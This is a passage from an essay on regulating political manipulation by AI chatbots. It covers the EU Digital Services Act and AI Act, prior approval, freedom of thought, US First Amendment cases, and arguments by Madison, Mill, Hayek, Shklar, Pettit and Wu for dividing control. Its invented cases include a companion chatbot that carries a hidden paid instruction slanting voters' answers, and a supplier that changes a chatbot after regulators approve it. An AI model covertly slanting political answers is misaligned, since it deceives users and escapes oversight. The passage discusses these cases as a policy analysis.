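The search feature now has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT this way. It is unclear how far the duties apply when someone chats without searching the web. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. The law might or might not cover a political conversation that relies only on what the model learned in training, depending on how the Commission and the courts interpret "related systems".

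"Systemic risk" is a much looser standard than the four conditions in Article 5, because officials do not have to identify a technique or anyone it harmed. The company first assesses the risk and chooses its remedies, and then auditors and the Commission judge the result. If the pension chatbot belonged to a supplier of ChatGPT's size, its lawyers might conclude that answers about pensions could affect an election, and that the easiest way to reduce the risk is to give a short neutral paragraph and a link to the ministry. Users would then get the same answer that the director's telephone call produced, although no official had asked for it. This is a guess about how a cautious company might behave, but Google did restrict what Gemini would say about elections in several countries.

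Other parts of the DSA make that outcome less likely. Threats to media pluralism are one of the listed risks, so Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should also examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. A supplier that referred every question about pensions to the ministry would also have to defend that choice. The Commission supervises ChatGPT together with the Irish regulator, so another country's prime minister couldn't dismiss the person in charge.

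The rules on access to data may be the most useful, because they help outsiders detect a slant without giving anyone the power to remove an answer. Vetted researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and check whether its remedies work. Other researchers have a right to any data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, though they may not learn much about private conversations from it. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

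The companion chatbot in the invented case had two million users, far too few for these duties to apply, but that could still be enough people to decide a close national election.

### Specialist agencies and prior approval

A specialist agency's discretion depends mainly on what it can do with its conclusions. If it can only investigate and publish, everyone remains free to disbelieve it, but if it can block a chatbot on its own judgement, it has the same kind of power as the invented agency described earlier.

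An agency limited to foreign influence, like those France and Sweden have run for years, has to determine who is behind an argument rather than whether it manipulates people. Investigators can often establish this from payments and account records. Such an agency would have no authority over the companion chatbot, because the candidate's backers were presumably citizens. Officials could also abuse the rule. Foreign accounts often repeat arguments that citizens are already making, so an official could discredit the pension chatbot by truthfully pointing out that a hostile government's accounts were sharing its answers.

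Such an agency could also try to persuade people itself. The AI Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. The European Commission cites a court definition of national security that includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilize a country's political or social structures. A government might argue that a covert chatbot aimed at supporters of an extremist party fits that definition. The Act would still cover the chatbot if it also served another purpose, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a state can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. But outsiders would have to discover the chatbot before anyone could test those limits.

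Prior approval gives officials the most discretion, because they decide before the public has heard anything. India briefly asked for this in a March 2024 advisory, and China requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. (The American purchasing order is milder, because it only sets conditions for models the government buys.) A supplier that needs permission can be kept off the market if officials never reply to its application. It has no refusal to challenge in court and no users to complain about losing the product.

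Prior approval gives the state a lot of power but still misses a lot. An agency might test a chatbot thoroughly and approve it in March, and the supplier could add a hidden instruction in a few minutes in May. To catch this, officials would have to approve every change, which would be far too slow, or inspect the chatbot again later, which they could do without the power of prior approval.

The AI Act restrains the state through a form of prior approval. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public places, where the law allows it at all, generally need authorization from a judge or an independent administrative authority. A legislature could reduce the government's discretion in the same way by requiring a ministry to get authorization before using a persuasive chatbot on its own citizens.

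The table ranks the rules from least to most discretion for a country where courts can review official orders. How a rule is drafted could move it up or down. For example, a list of forbidden training text is much less dangerous if parliament has to vote on each entry than if a minister can add one.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | When | Who can appeal | Manipulation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
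| AI labels and fixed settings | A visible fact about the product | An inspector | After release | The supplier, with simple evidence | Persuasion that works despite the label |
| Liability | Proven harm to someone | A court | After the harm | Either side | Harm that is spread thinly or that nobody notices |
| Limits on personal data | Use of data without consent | An inspector or data regulator | Usually after release | The supplier | Persuasion that needs no personal data |
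| Ban on techniques (Article 5) | A technique, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | A national authority, sometimes the Commission | Usually after release, but possibly before any harm | The supplier; users have little say | Political manipulation with no recognized harm |
| Forbidden training text | Text on an official list | Whoever writes the list | Before the model exists | The supplier; users never know what is missing | Techniques a model learns from ordinary writing |
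| Duty to reduce systemic risk | A possible effect on elections, health or rights | The company first, then auditors and the Commission | Continuously | The supplier, but nobody if it censors itself | Small services |
| Agency that can block "manipulation" | The agency's opinion | Its director | At any time, including during a campaign | The supplier, perhaps too late | Manipulation by the government's friends |
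| Prior approval | Any wish to release a model | A licensing official | Before release | The supplier, if it ever gets a decision | Changes made after approval |

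## Rights that limit state power over thought and speech

A tightly worded statute restrains officials only until a new majority rewrites it. Even if parliament had given the election agency's director a fixed term, the next prime minister could have asked parliament to abolish it. Constitutions and human rights treaties are harder to change, and judges can rule that a statute violates them.

### Freedom of thought in international law

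Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most countries have joined, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, said in *General comment No. 22* (1993) that freedom of thought covers all matters and that states may not limit it at all or suspend it in an emergency. States may restrict how people put a belief into practice, but only through law and only where necessary for ends such as public safety or the rights of others. They may restrict expression under similar conditions. The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) gives the right to hold an opinion the same unconditional protection as thought, including the right to change that opinion for any reason.

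The usual justification for making freedom of thought absolute, but not freedom of speech, is that speech can injure others while a private thought can't, so the state has nothing to weigh against it. But an absolute right needs a clear scope, and hardly anyone has defined the scope of this one. Shaheed (2021), the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first full attempt within the United Nations in *Freedom of thought*. He found that the Human Rights Committee had decided nearly every relevant complaint under some other right. The one possible exception was the complaint of Kang Yong-joo, whom South Korea held in solitary confinement for 13 years while it offered better treatment to prisoners who renounced communism.

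Shaheed suggests that the right to freedom of thought has four parts. Nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts or alter their thoughts by impermissible means. Nobody may punish people for their thoughts, including thoughts that a machine has wrongly attributed to them. States may also have to create conditions in which people can think freely, though he is unsure what that would require.

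The ban on forced disclosure could affect the inspectors who read the companion chatbot's records. Shaheed notes that the European Court of Human Rights has treated an intention to vote for a party as a thought, and the records revealed many such intentions. However, the users had already put these intentions into words, and Shaheed sees complications in giving absolute protection to search histories and similar records. Privacy law already protects such records, but investigators can override that protection for a good enough reason.

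Impermissible alteration includes coercion, direct interference with the brain and, according to a growing number of lawyers, manipulation. It does not include ordinary persuasion. To tell the two apart, Shaheed would ask whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, whether the influencer exploited greater power, and whether there was harm. A ministry would probably fail this test if it secretly ran a companion chatbot to build support for its pension reform, but probably not if it used a labelled official chatbot to argue openly for the reform.

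Because the right is absolute, the cases in between are awkward. Shaheed observes that influence that undermines rational decisions may breach the right even if the result is good. So if a health ministry hid its aim while talking people out of a conspiracy theory, and a court called that manipulation, no public benefit could excuse it. Judges who dislike that outcome will be tempted to define manipulation so narrowly that it covers little besides brainwashing.

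### The duty to protect people from others

States also have a duty under international law to protect people's rights from private parties. *Think Again* (2025), published by the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), applies this duty to AI. It argues that private companies build most AI systems outside democratic oversight and that their commercial priorities may not match the public interest, so states have a duty to create and protect an environment in which people can think freely.

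ODIHR recommends that states pass laws and set up institutions for this purpose, though its recommendations don't bind the OSCE's members. It also recommends making human rights impact assessments standard throughout an AI system's life, and says these should consider freedom of thought as a right of its own. ODIHR wants states to collect data on whether AI systems respect human rights, teach critical thinking, train the people who build and buy AI, and protect independent media. It also asks for public debate on AI, including on whether to use it at all.

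Most of these measures give officials no say over what a chatbot tells anyone. The laws and institutions might, because ODIHR wants protection from "subtle but effective manipulation" and someone would have to identify it. ODIHR reproduces a test proposed by the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre and a colleague. The test adds factors such as how long the exposure lasts, whether it exploits weaknesses revealed by personal data, and whether people can in practice say no. These factors would help distinguish a leaflet from an AI companion that someone talks to every night, but they would still leave an agency a lot to interpret.

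Some of the people Shaheed consulted were alarmed by the idea of a duty to create good conditions for thought. A state that decides what those conditions are, they warned, could use the duty to justify control of information, mass propaganda and re-education. Shaheed's own report includes an example. Monitors told him that China was detaining Uyghurs in camps that it promoted as a way to "wash brains" and "cleanse hearts" of extreme religious ideas. Any government can attribute a belief it dislikes to someone else's manipulation, and then call its own indoctrination the cure. (China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.)

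In a democracy, the misuse would look more like a legal argument. The director who blocked the pension chatbot could say that pensioners' freedom of thought is absolute and the supplier's freedom of expression is not, so freedom of thought must take priority. He would be confusing what a state may not do with what it must prevent. The closest comparison is torture, which a state may never commit, but its duty to stop private people from committing it is a duty to take reasonable measures that respect everyone else's rights. An order to block a chatbot restricts expression, so it must be based on a clear law and shown to be necessary. A law against anything that "manipulates voters" is not clear. Courts have said so little about freedom of thought, though, that the director could still try his argument.

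### American limits on censorship

The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that people could not enforce it directly in American courts. They rely instead on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reviewed Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found in his home. Georgia claimed a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. Writing for the Court, Justice Thurgood Marshall doubted that this was anything more than a claim to control the moral content of their thoughts. He wrote that the country's constitutional heritage "rebels at the thought of giving government the power to control men's minds".

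The ruling is narrow. The court later let states punish people for distributing obscene films and for possessing child pornography. Stanley had also chosen his films and knew what they were. The case therefore supports someone who wants to talk to a fiercely partisan chatbot more than it supports a supplier that hides its chatbot's partisanship.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted social media companies' freedom to remove or demote posts. Legislators in both states thought the companies were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed, and that a state may not interfere in order to impose "its own vision of ideological balance". If the same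 reasoning applies to chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission would find it hard to punish a supplier for a model's political bias.

First Amendment protection for content moderation may not apply to some automated systems. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

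### Pressure without an order

American courts also forbid some informal government pressure on speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of telling the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade companies to cut ties with it, but they may not coerce companies into doing so. But an appeals court later gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

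*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such cases are to bring. Two states and five individuals sued, alleging that the Biden administration had pressed social networks to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, largely because they had not linked particular removals to particular officials. The platforms had their own rules and had been removing similar posts before the pressure began. The court did not decide whether the officials had acted unconstitutionally.

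A chatbot user would be even worse off than someone whose post disappears, who at least knows what is missing. The pensioner in the invented case never learns of the director's telephone call.

The Trump administration settled the Murthy litigation in March 2026. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026), the settlement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies, one for public health and one for cybersecurity, from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. Officials may still give the companies information or call a post wrong, as long as they attach no threat. The Department of Justice (2026) presented the agreement as a defence of free speech and cited a trial judge's finding that officials had probably caused some removals. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* calls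 the settlement a manufactured win in a case the plaintiffs had lost.

The settlement is narrow. It names five social networks, and its terms concern posts on social media. Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts. It does not cover the White House or the Federal Trade Commission. It also would not stop an official from pressing a supplier to change a chatbot's hidden instructions, though *Vullo* might.

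### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

All these protections apply only to speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output qualifies. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment covers. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

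As *The Listener's First Amendment* explains, the company had not told the judge why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed her decision. By contrast, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host had embezzled money, much as it would to a publisher's statement, and ruled for OpenAI.

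Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI output deserves protection because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever the source, and because suppliers make expressive choices, as editors do, when they select training text, set objectives and decide what a model will refuse. FIRE predicts in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without such protection, government would gain "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns that officials could then ban chatbots for criticizing the administration.

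The objection to comparing the supplier with an editor is that an editor can read an article before printing it. Nobody at the supplier reads an answer before the user does, and the model that wrote it has no opinion to express. A supplier that doesn't know what its model will output has a weak claim that each sentence is its own message. The warnings about censorship are well founded and give reasons to want protection, but they don't establish that a model's output is speech.

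This objection is weaker against the right to receive ideas, because that right doesn't depend on the speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The law violated the First Amendment rights of the American addressees, even though the foreign writers had no obvious claim to the amendment's protection. By the same reasoning, a user could challenge an order that removed four arguments from a chatbot's answer about pensions, regardless of who or what wrote them.

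The choice between the two grounds matters considerably for manipulation. Editorial control belongs to the supplier, which could use it to defend a slant that users don't know about. A right held by the user gives much less support to concealment and fits well with rules that make suppliers disclose who paid for an answer or what instructions shaped it.

### Laws against political deepfakes

Courts have decided more about AI-generated election videos, since the person who posts one is plainly a speaker. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. California soon passed two laws. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive media about candidates around elections. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such material when users reported it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by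 Judge* (2025) describes.

Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839. He ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that the state had not used the least restrictive means available. The law allowed parody with a label, but the required label would have filled Kohls's screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 because it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He also rejected AB 2655, but because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California has appealed that ruling, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the plaintiff's lawyers.

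A federal judge in Hawaii later struck down a similar law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*, the state could not rely on the traditional exceptions for fraud and defamation because the law covered speech that merely had a "risk of harming" a candidate. In Minnesota, however, courts refused to block a deepfake law early in a case that Kohls helped bring, partly because he labels his videos as parody and so seemed to face little risk from the law.

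The rulings in California and Hawaii suggest that the invented election law would fail in an American court. That would protect the pension chatbot, but it would also make it harder for the director to defend blocking the companion chatbot eleven days before the vote, because American judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. She would have a stronger case if she relied on the hidden payment from a candidate's backers rather than on the manipulation, since the Supreme Court has upheld rules requiring election advertisers to reveal who is paying.

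### When the government does the persuading

The First Amendment restricts what a government does to other people's speech but places few limits on the government's own. Under the government speech doctrine, an agency that speaks for itself may take a side without giving the other side space. Some such rule is unavoidable, since a health department that campaigns against smoking can't also be required to pay for advertisements promoting it. Voters who dislike the government's message can elect different officials.

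That remedy works only if voters know who is speaking. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), cattle producers objected to paying a compulsory fee for the federal "Beef. It's What's for Dinner" campaign. The Supreme Court held that the advertisements were government speech, even though many were credited to "America's Beef Producers". Justice David Souter argued in dissent that citizens cannot hold a government to account for a message it does not admit is its own. Although the case was about the fee, it offers little support for the argument that the Constitution requires an agency to disclose that it is behind a chatbot.

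Congress has filled part of the gap. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorized broadcasts and publications for foreign audiences, and amendments in 1972 and 1985 barred the government from distributing that material at home, but by 2012 anyone could find it online. An amendment passed that year lets the State Department and the agency that runs the Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, make their material available to Americans on request.

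The amendment still bars the two agencies from spending the money for these programmes on influencing public opinion in the United States, so the common criticism that it legalized domestic propaganda goes too far. But the ban has never covered the rest of the government, and it is poorly suited to AI, because a language model trained on the Voice of America's free text can repeat it to Americans without any official having tried to reach them.

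Annual spending laws impose a broader restriction by forbidding agencies to use their budgets for unauthorized "publicity or propaganda". The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, interprets this to include covert messages. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rule by writing a message in favour of its clean-water policy for supporters to post from their own social media accounts. The supporters' followers could not tell that the agency had written it. An unlabelled chatbot that argued for a department's policies would hide its source in much the same way. The office could report a violation but could not order the department to shut the chatbot down.

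### What rights leave to the suppliers

These rights mostly bind governments, so a supplier that secretly slants its model does not violate the First Amendment or directly violate the Covenant. After *Moody*, it may also be able to claim that the slant is its own protected expression. Stronger limits on the state make it harder for anyone to restrain the supplier.

Defenders of the American approach reply that this is deliberate, because only the government can fine or jail people for what they say. Barthold regards the alarm about AI as the latest in a long series of panics over new media and sees no reason to bend established principles for it. That is a good answer to vague fears, but a weaker one when a chatbot has an instruction hidden from its user.

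The legal scholar Daniel Lyons gives a more practical reply. He argued in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) that many outputs deserve protection, but a week later he pointed out in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that the law can still punish content the First Amendment doesn't protect. The companion chatbot's supplier could therefore face a claim if it defrauded its users. But the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* says lawsuits will probably restrict chatbots more than legislation will. In 1991 an appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom guide, partly because it feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

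Disclosure rules interfere less with speech, but they can still be challenged in court. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the answers would reveal the companies' views on contested subjects. A law requiring companies to publish a chatbot's hidden instructions might fare better, because the instructions already exist and the companies would not have to characterize them.

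International law does more to cover companies. Shaheed asks them to assess how their products might violate freedom of thought, publish regular reports and let independent researchers study their systems. The UN principles behind these requests don't bind companies unless a state turns them into law, and that state may want the same power over thought for itself. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) finds that human rights law in practice protects people too little against techniques such as microtargeting, which tailors messages to personal data.

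German courts apply constitutional rights to disputes between private parties. In May 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a small far-right party's page until the European election was over, without deciding the underlying case. Two years later the country's highest civil court ruled that Facebook may enforce rules stricter than the criminal law, but must tell users when it removes a post and give them a chance to respond. Judges imposed these duties at the request of the people Facebook had shut out, and no agency had to define manipulation. But this method depends on people noticing what a company has done, and they are much less likely to notice a slanted AI answer than a removed post.

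## The philosophical case for dividing control

Constitutional rights mostly restrain governments and leave suppliers free. Dispersal, or dividing control over an information system among several independent holders, could restrain both, because nobody has to decide in advance which to trust. Philosophers argued for dividing power long before there were computers, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect what a country should divide and how far.

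### Setting officials against one another

The best-known argument comes from James Madison (1788) in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. Madison argued that people need a government because they are not angels. Those who govern aren't angels either, so the government must first control the governed and then itself. He considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that people need others as well. Because he thought limits written on paper had proved inadequate, he wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that the constitution should give officials in each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches.

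For divided control to work, each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and little influence over their pay. The hypothetical election agency fails this test because the prime minister appoints its director and can dismiss her. Madison made an exception for judges because he thought a permanent post soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A long fixed term might give the director some of the same independence.

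But Madison might not have wanted an agency that was independent of everybody. He considered protecting minorities from majorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but called this "a precarious security" because the authority might side with the majority or turn against both sides. He preferred a large country with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would seldom form. A body of experts who answered to nobody and decided what chatbots could say would be rather like the hereditary ruler.

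Madison expected officials to defend the branch they served. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the American law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes object that politicians soon came to defend their parties instead. A legislature controlled by the president's party has little reason to resist the president. The problem is worse in a parliamentary country, where the prime minister usually leads the majority. The director who blocked the pension chatbot was a party colleague of the prime minister, and most members of parliament stood to gain from the same silence about pensions. Nobody in parliament or the courts heard the director's telephone call, so even an ambitious rival would not have known there was an encroachment to resist.

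### One teacher among many

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) addresses power over belief more directly in its last chapter, which discusses schools. Mill wanted the law to require every child to be educated and the state to pay for families who could not afford it, but he didn't want the state to run most schools. He argued that state education moulds people to be alike, in whatever way pleases the dominant power, whether a monarch, a priesthood or the majority. The better such schooling works, he thought, the more it becomes "a despotism over the mind". Mill believed that people develop by trying out different opinions and ways of living, so a state school should exist only as "one among many competing experiments", where it might help keep up standards. He made an exception for countries that had no other way to provide schools.

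A public chatbot such as Switzerland's Apertus, which Sanders and Schneier encourage people to try, is consistent with this argument as long as it has rivals. It would no longer be consistent if the government made it the only chatbot schools could use. Mill's exception might cover a language with so few speakers that no company will build a good model for it.

Mill also saw that a state could shape opinion through the examinations it set for other people's schools. On religion and politics, he wanted to test only whether pupils knew who held an opinion and on what grounds, not whether it was true. A regulator could examine chatbots in the same way, by asking for the arguments for and against the pension reform and having each side check the arguments given for its position. Mill also thought it too dangerous to let governments bar people from a profession for failing an examination. By analogy,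 a chatbot that did badly would get a poor published mark but stay on the market.

Mill wanted to confine the examinations to "facts and positive science", but it is hard to decide which claims qualify and which are disputed. If officials class the ministry's estimate of what the reform will cost pensioners as a fact, and its critics' estimate as an opinion, they have taken a side before testing any chatbot.

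Mill was less hostile to restraining persuaders than his reputation suggests. He thought that if people are allowed to do something, others should generally be free to advise them to do it, but he was unsure about advisers who profit from the advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house. He saw "considerable force" in the argument that the state may keep such people's solicitations away so that everyone chooses for themselves as far as possible, though he declined to say whether it was strong enough. The same reasoning would apply to the companion chatbot, whose supplier was paid for its advice, but not to the pension chatbot. However, Mill was writing about vices that mainly harm the gambler himself, and a vote affects everyone.

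Mill ended with a general rule that government should divide power as widely as efficiency allows, but collect information at the centre and spread it from there. In local government, for example, a central body would have the right to know everything local officers did, but could hold them only to rules the legislature had made, by going to court or appealing to their voters. An election agency on this model could read every hidden instruction that suppliers give their chatbots and publish what it found, but would need a judge's order to block a chatbot. Mill had in mind matters such as poor relief, where central records gave officials little power over anyone's opinions. Records of users' conversations with chatbots would give them far more, so collecting those in one place would also concentrate power. The rule therefore seems safe for suppliers' instructions but not for users' conversations.

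### How planning reaches opinion

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a government which sets out to plan an economy will end up planning opinion as well. A complete plan has to rank everyone's needs against everyone else's. People in a free society don't agree on a ranking, so the planners make one up. The plan works badly if people merely obey it, so they have to come to see its aims as their own. To justify those aims, the planners make claims about causes and effects, which become part of the official doctrine. Doubting these claims begins to look like disloyalty because it weakens the common effort, and the authorities end up suppressing facts as well as opinions.

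Hayek thought propaganda existed in free societies as well as dictatorships, and that what mattered was whether it all pushed in one direction. Competing persuaders may each mislead people, but if one body controls every source of information, he thought, even the most intelligent and independent people cannot entirely escape its influence. He used this argument against intellectuals who said that advertising and the example of the upper classes already shaped popular opinion, so the state might as well shape it for the better. Hayek agreed that most people take most of their opinions ready-made, but he denied that it therefore makes no difference if everybody has to follow the same lead. In his view, freedom of thought works when any idea can find somebody to argue for it, even if few people ever do. Elsewhere in *The Road to Serfdom*, he applied the same reasoning to power in general, arguing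 that socialists who take power from many private owners and give it to a single body make it far greater, though they believe they are only transferring it.

The argument depends heavily on the plan being comprehensive. Britain's Labour government nationalized coal, the railways and much else after 1945, and its opponents criticized it freely until they replaced it in 1951. An agency that only protected elections would be even less like Hayek's planners, although its officials would also be tempted to treat doubts about their findings as help for the manipulators. His warning fits China's rules better, because the "core socialist values" are meant to cover all of public life. His point about a single source also applies to private companies. If almost everyone in a country relied on one company's chatbot, its answers could all lean the same way without any government plan.

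### Fear without hope of improvement

Mill and Hayek both expected free argument to improve what people believe. Judith Shklar's liberalism of fear instead bases the case for dividing power on the cruelty that governments can inflict, because their agents have "unique resources of physical might" (quoted in SEPAD's *Social Theory*). Someone who thinks that public debate rarely makes anyone wiser can therefore still accept her case. As Hall explains, she set her view apart from the "liberalism of personal development" that she associated with Mill.

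Shklar also defended private property, partly because it helps to "divide social power", according to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*. By that reasoning, private ownership of chatbots gives some protection against the government, though not much if two or three companies own all the popular ones. Douglass and Hall (2025), in *Judith Shklar's Ethos of Skeptical Vigilance*, add that she relied on citizens as well as institutions. They find four virtues in her work, including a healthy apprehension of state power and being a good loser. She was wary of letting the state teach such virtues, which is understandable because a government chatbot is unlikely to teach people to distrust the government.

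Her argument is weakest where manipulation is pleasant. Hall quotes her definition of cruelty as the deliberate infliction of physical, and secondarily emotional, pain on the weak by the strong. A government that gently talked people into agreeing with it through a chatbot they enjoyed would not hurt or frighten them. The political theorist Michael Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, objects more generally that a politics of escaping from danger depends on hope, because people put up defences to protect something they value. A liberal who wants to explain what is wrong with painless manipulation has to say what its victims have lost.

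### Freedom from domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom requires more than not being interfered with. He considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks this slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only for as long as the master stays kind. Since the slave knows this, he will probably flatter the master and keep out of his way. Pettit calls the kind of freedom he lacks freedom as non-domination.

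Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices that another person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to take account of the interests and opinions of the person affected. Pettit counts physical force, threats and manipulation as interference, and under manipulation he includes shaping people's beliefs by deceptive or non-rational means.

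A supplier can therefore dominate its users even if it has never slanted an answer. If it can change what its chatbot tells them about politics whenever it likes, and they would neither find out nor be able to object, their position is something like the slave's, though much milder because they can stop using the chatbot. An official can detect this kind of domination without a theory of which answers are manipulative. He has to find out who can change the instructions, who would know about a change and what users could do about it.

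Pettit distinguishes private domination, which he calls *dominium*, from domination by the state, which he calls *imperium*. His reasoning about the two runs as follows:

1. People are unfree to the extent that anyone can interfere with them arbitrarily.
2. Some private parties are strong enough to do this, so weaker people need protection.
3. Protection can come from giving weaker people the resources to defend themselves, or from a public authority strong enough to restrain the powerful.
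4. An authority that strong can interfere with everyone. If nothing forces it to take account of their interests, it dominates them too.
5. Interference that people can effectively control is not arbitrary, so a state can restrain private power without dominating anyone.

For the first four steps, Pettit agrees with the critics of protective powers that protecting people from private domination can produce public domination. At the fifth step, he rejects their view that a country must accept this new danger in order to have the protection. He sees the danger as a fault in how the country has set up the protective power, which it can correct without giving up the protection.

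Pettit's correction begins with familiar constitutional devices. Officials should act through general laws that people know in advance, several bodies should share power, and a bare majority should not be able to change the most basic laws. He doesn't think consent is enough, since nobody consents to each official decision and a majority can dominate a minority. People must be able to contest decisions. Officials therefore have to give reasons that people can challenge, every group needs a way to make its objections heard, and whoever hears them must be able to change the result. *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds the test that the losers should be able to put a decision down to bad luck rather than to the will of someone set against people like them.

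Pettit would accept that the first director in the invented case used her power well and her successor abused it, but he would still say the agency was already dominating the country under the first director. Only her conscience made her block the companion chatbot and leave accurate ones alone, so suppliers and users depended on her goodwill. Her successor had no more power than she did. A record of good decisions is therefore poor evidence that a protective power is safe.

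The law could make the power contestable by requiring the director to publish each order with her reasons and evidence, and by letting the supplier or any user appeal to a tribunal that the prime minister can't dismiss. With eleven days left before the vote, the tribunal would have to decide within two or three days. The companion chatbot's supplier would almost certainly have lost its appeal, because the tribunal could have read the hidden instruction. The director's successor would have had to explain in public why older people should not hear an accurate account of what the reform would cost them, and a pensioner could have appealed against the order herself.

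The telephone call would still escape challenge because it produced no order and no reasons. Pettit's principle implies that officials should have to record and disclose their contacts with suppliers, and face a penalty for hiding them. The principle also applies to the supplier, since users can contest a slant only if they know about the instructions that shape an AI system's political answers and can complain to someone outside the company.

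The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that people's freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether someone has the power to interfere. On their view, a supplier that will almost certainly never change its political answers takes away very little of its users' freedom. Thomas Simpson goes further in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), arguing that the people who are supposed to keep the state in check could also unite to crush any one of their neighbours. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, then everyone is always dominated. Pettit counts only a capacity that is more or less ready for use. That probably excludes most unorganized crowds, but it doesn't exclude a company that can rewrite an instruction in minutes. Carter and Kramer are right that probability matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention. But there is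 no reliable estimate of how likely an agency like this one is to be captured, while anyone can check the statute to see whether its decisions can be appealed.

Contestation also has a practical weakness, because some people can contest much more than others. A party could burden a small supplier with appeals, much as Democrats burdened small stations with complaints under the Fairness Doctrine. The tribunal would need power to dismiss hopeless cases quickly, and somebody could abuse that discretion too.

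### Makers, channels and government

Pettit's remedy applies after someone has made a decision that others want to challenge. In *The Master Switch* (2010), the American law professor Tim Wu proposes dividing an industry beforehand, so that fewer people can make such decisions. Wu took the title from Fred Friendly, who exposed the Democrats' campaign of complaints. Friendly said that the question of who controls the master switch comes before any question of free speech.

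Wu concludes from his history of the telephone, radio, film and television that the structure of an industry affects free speech as much as the constitution does. A company that owns both a channel and the material on it can favour its own material and shut out everyone else's. Governments find a few large companies easy to deal with, and those companies can use government to keep rivals away. He therefore proposes a "separations principle", under which those who produce information, those who own the networks that carry it, and those who control the devices or places where people receive it should stay independent of one another. Government should keep its distance from all three and not favour any company or technology.

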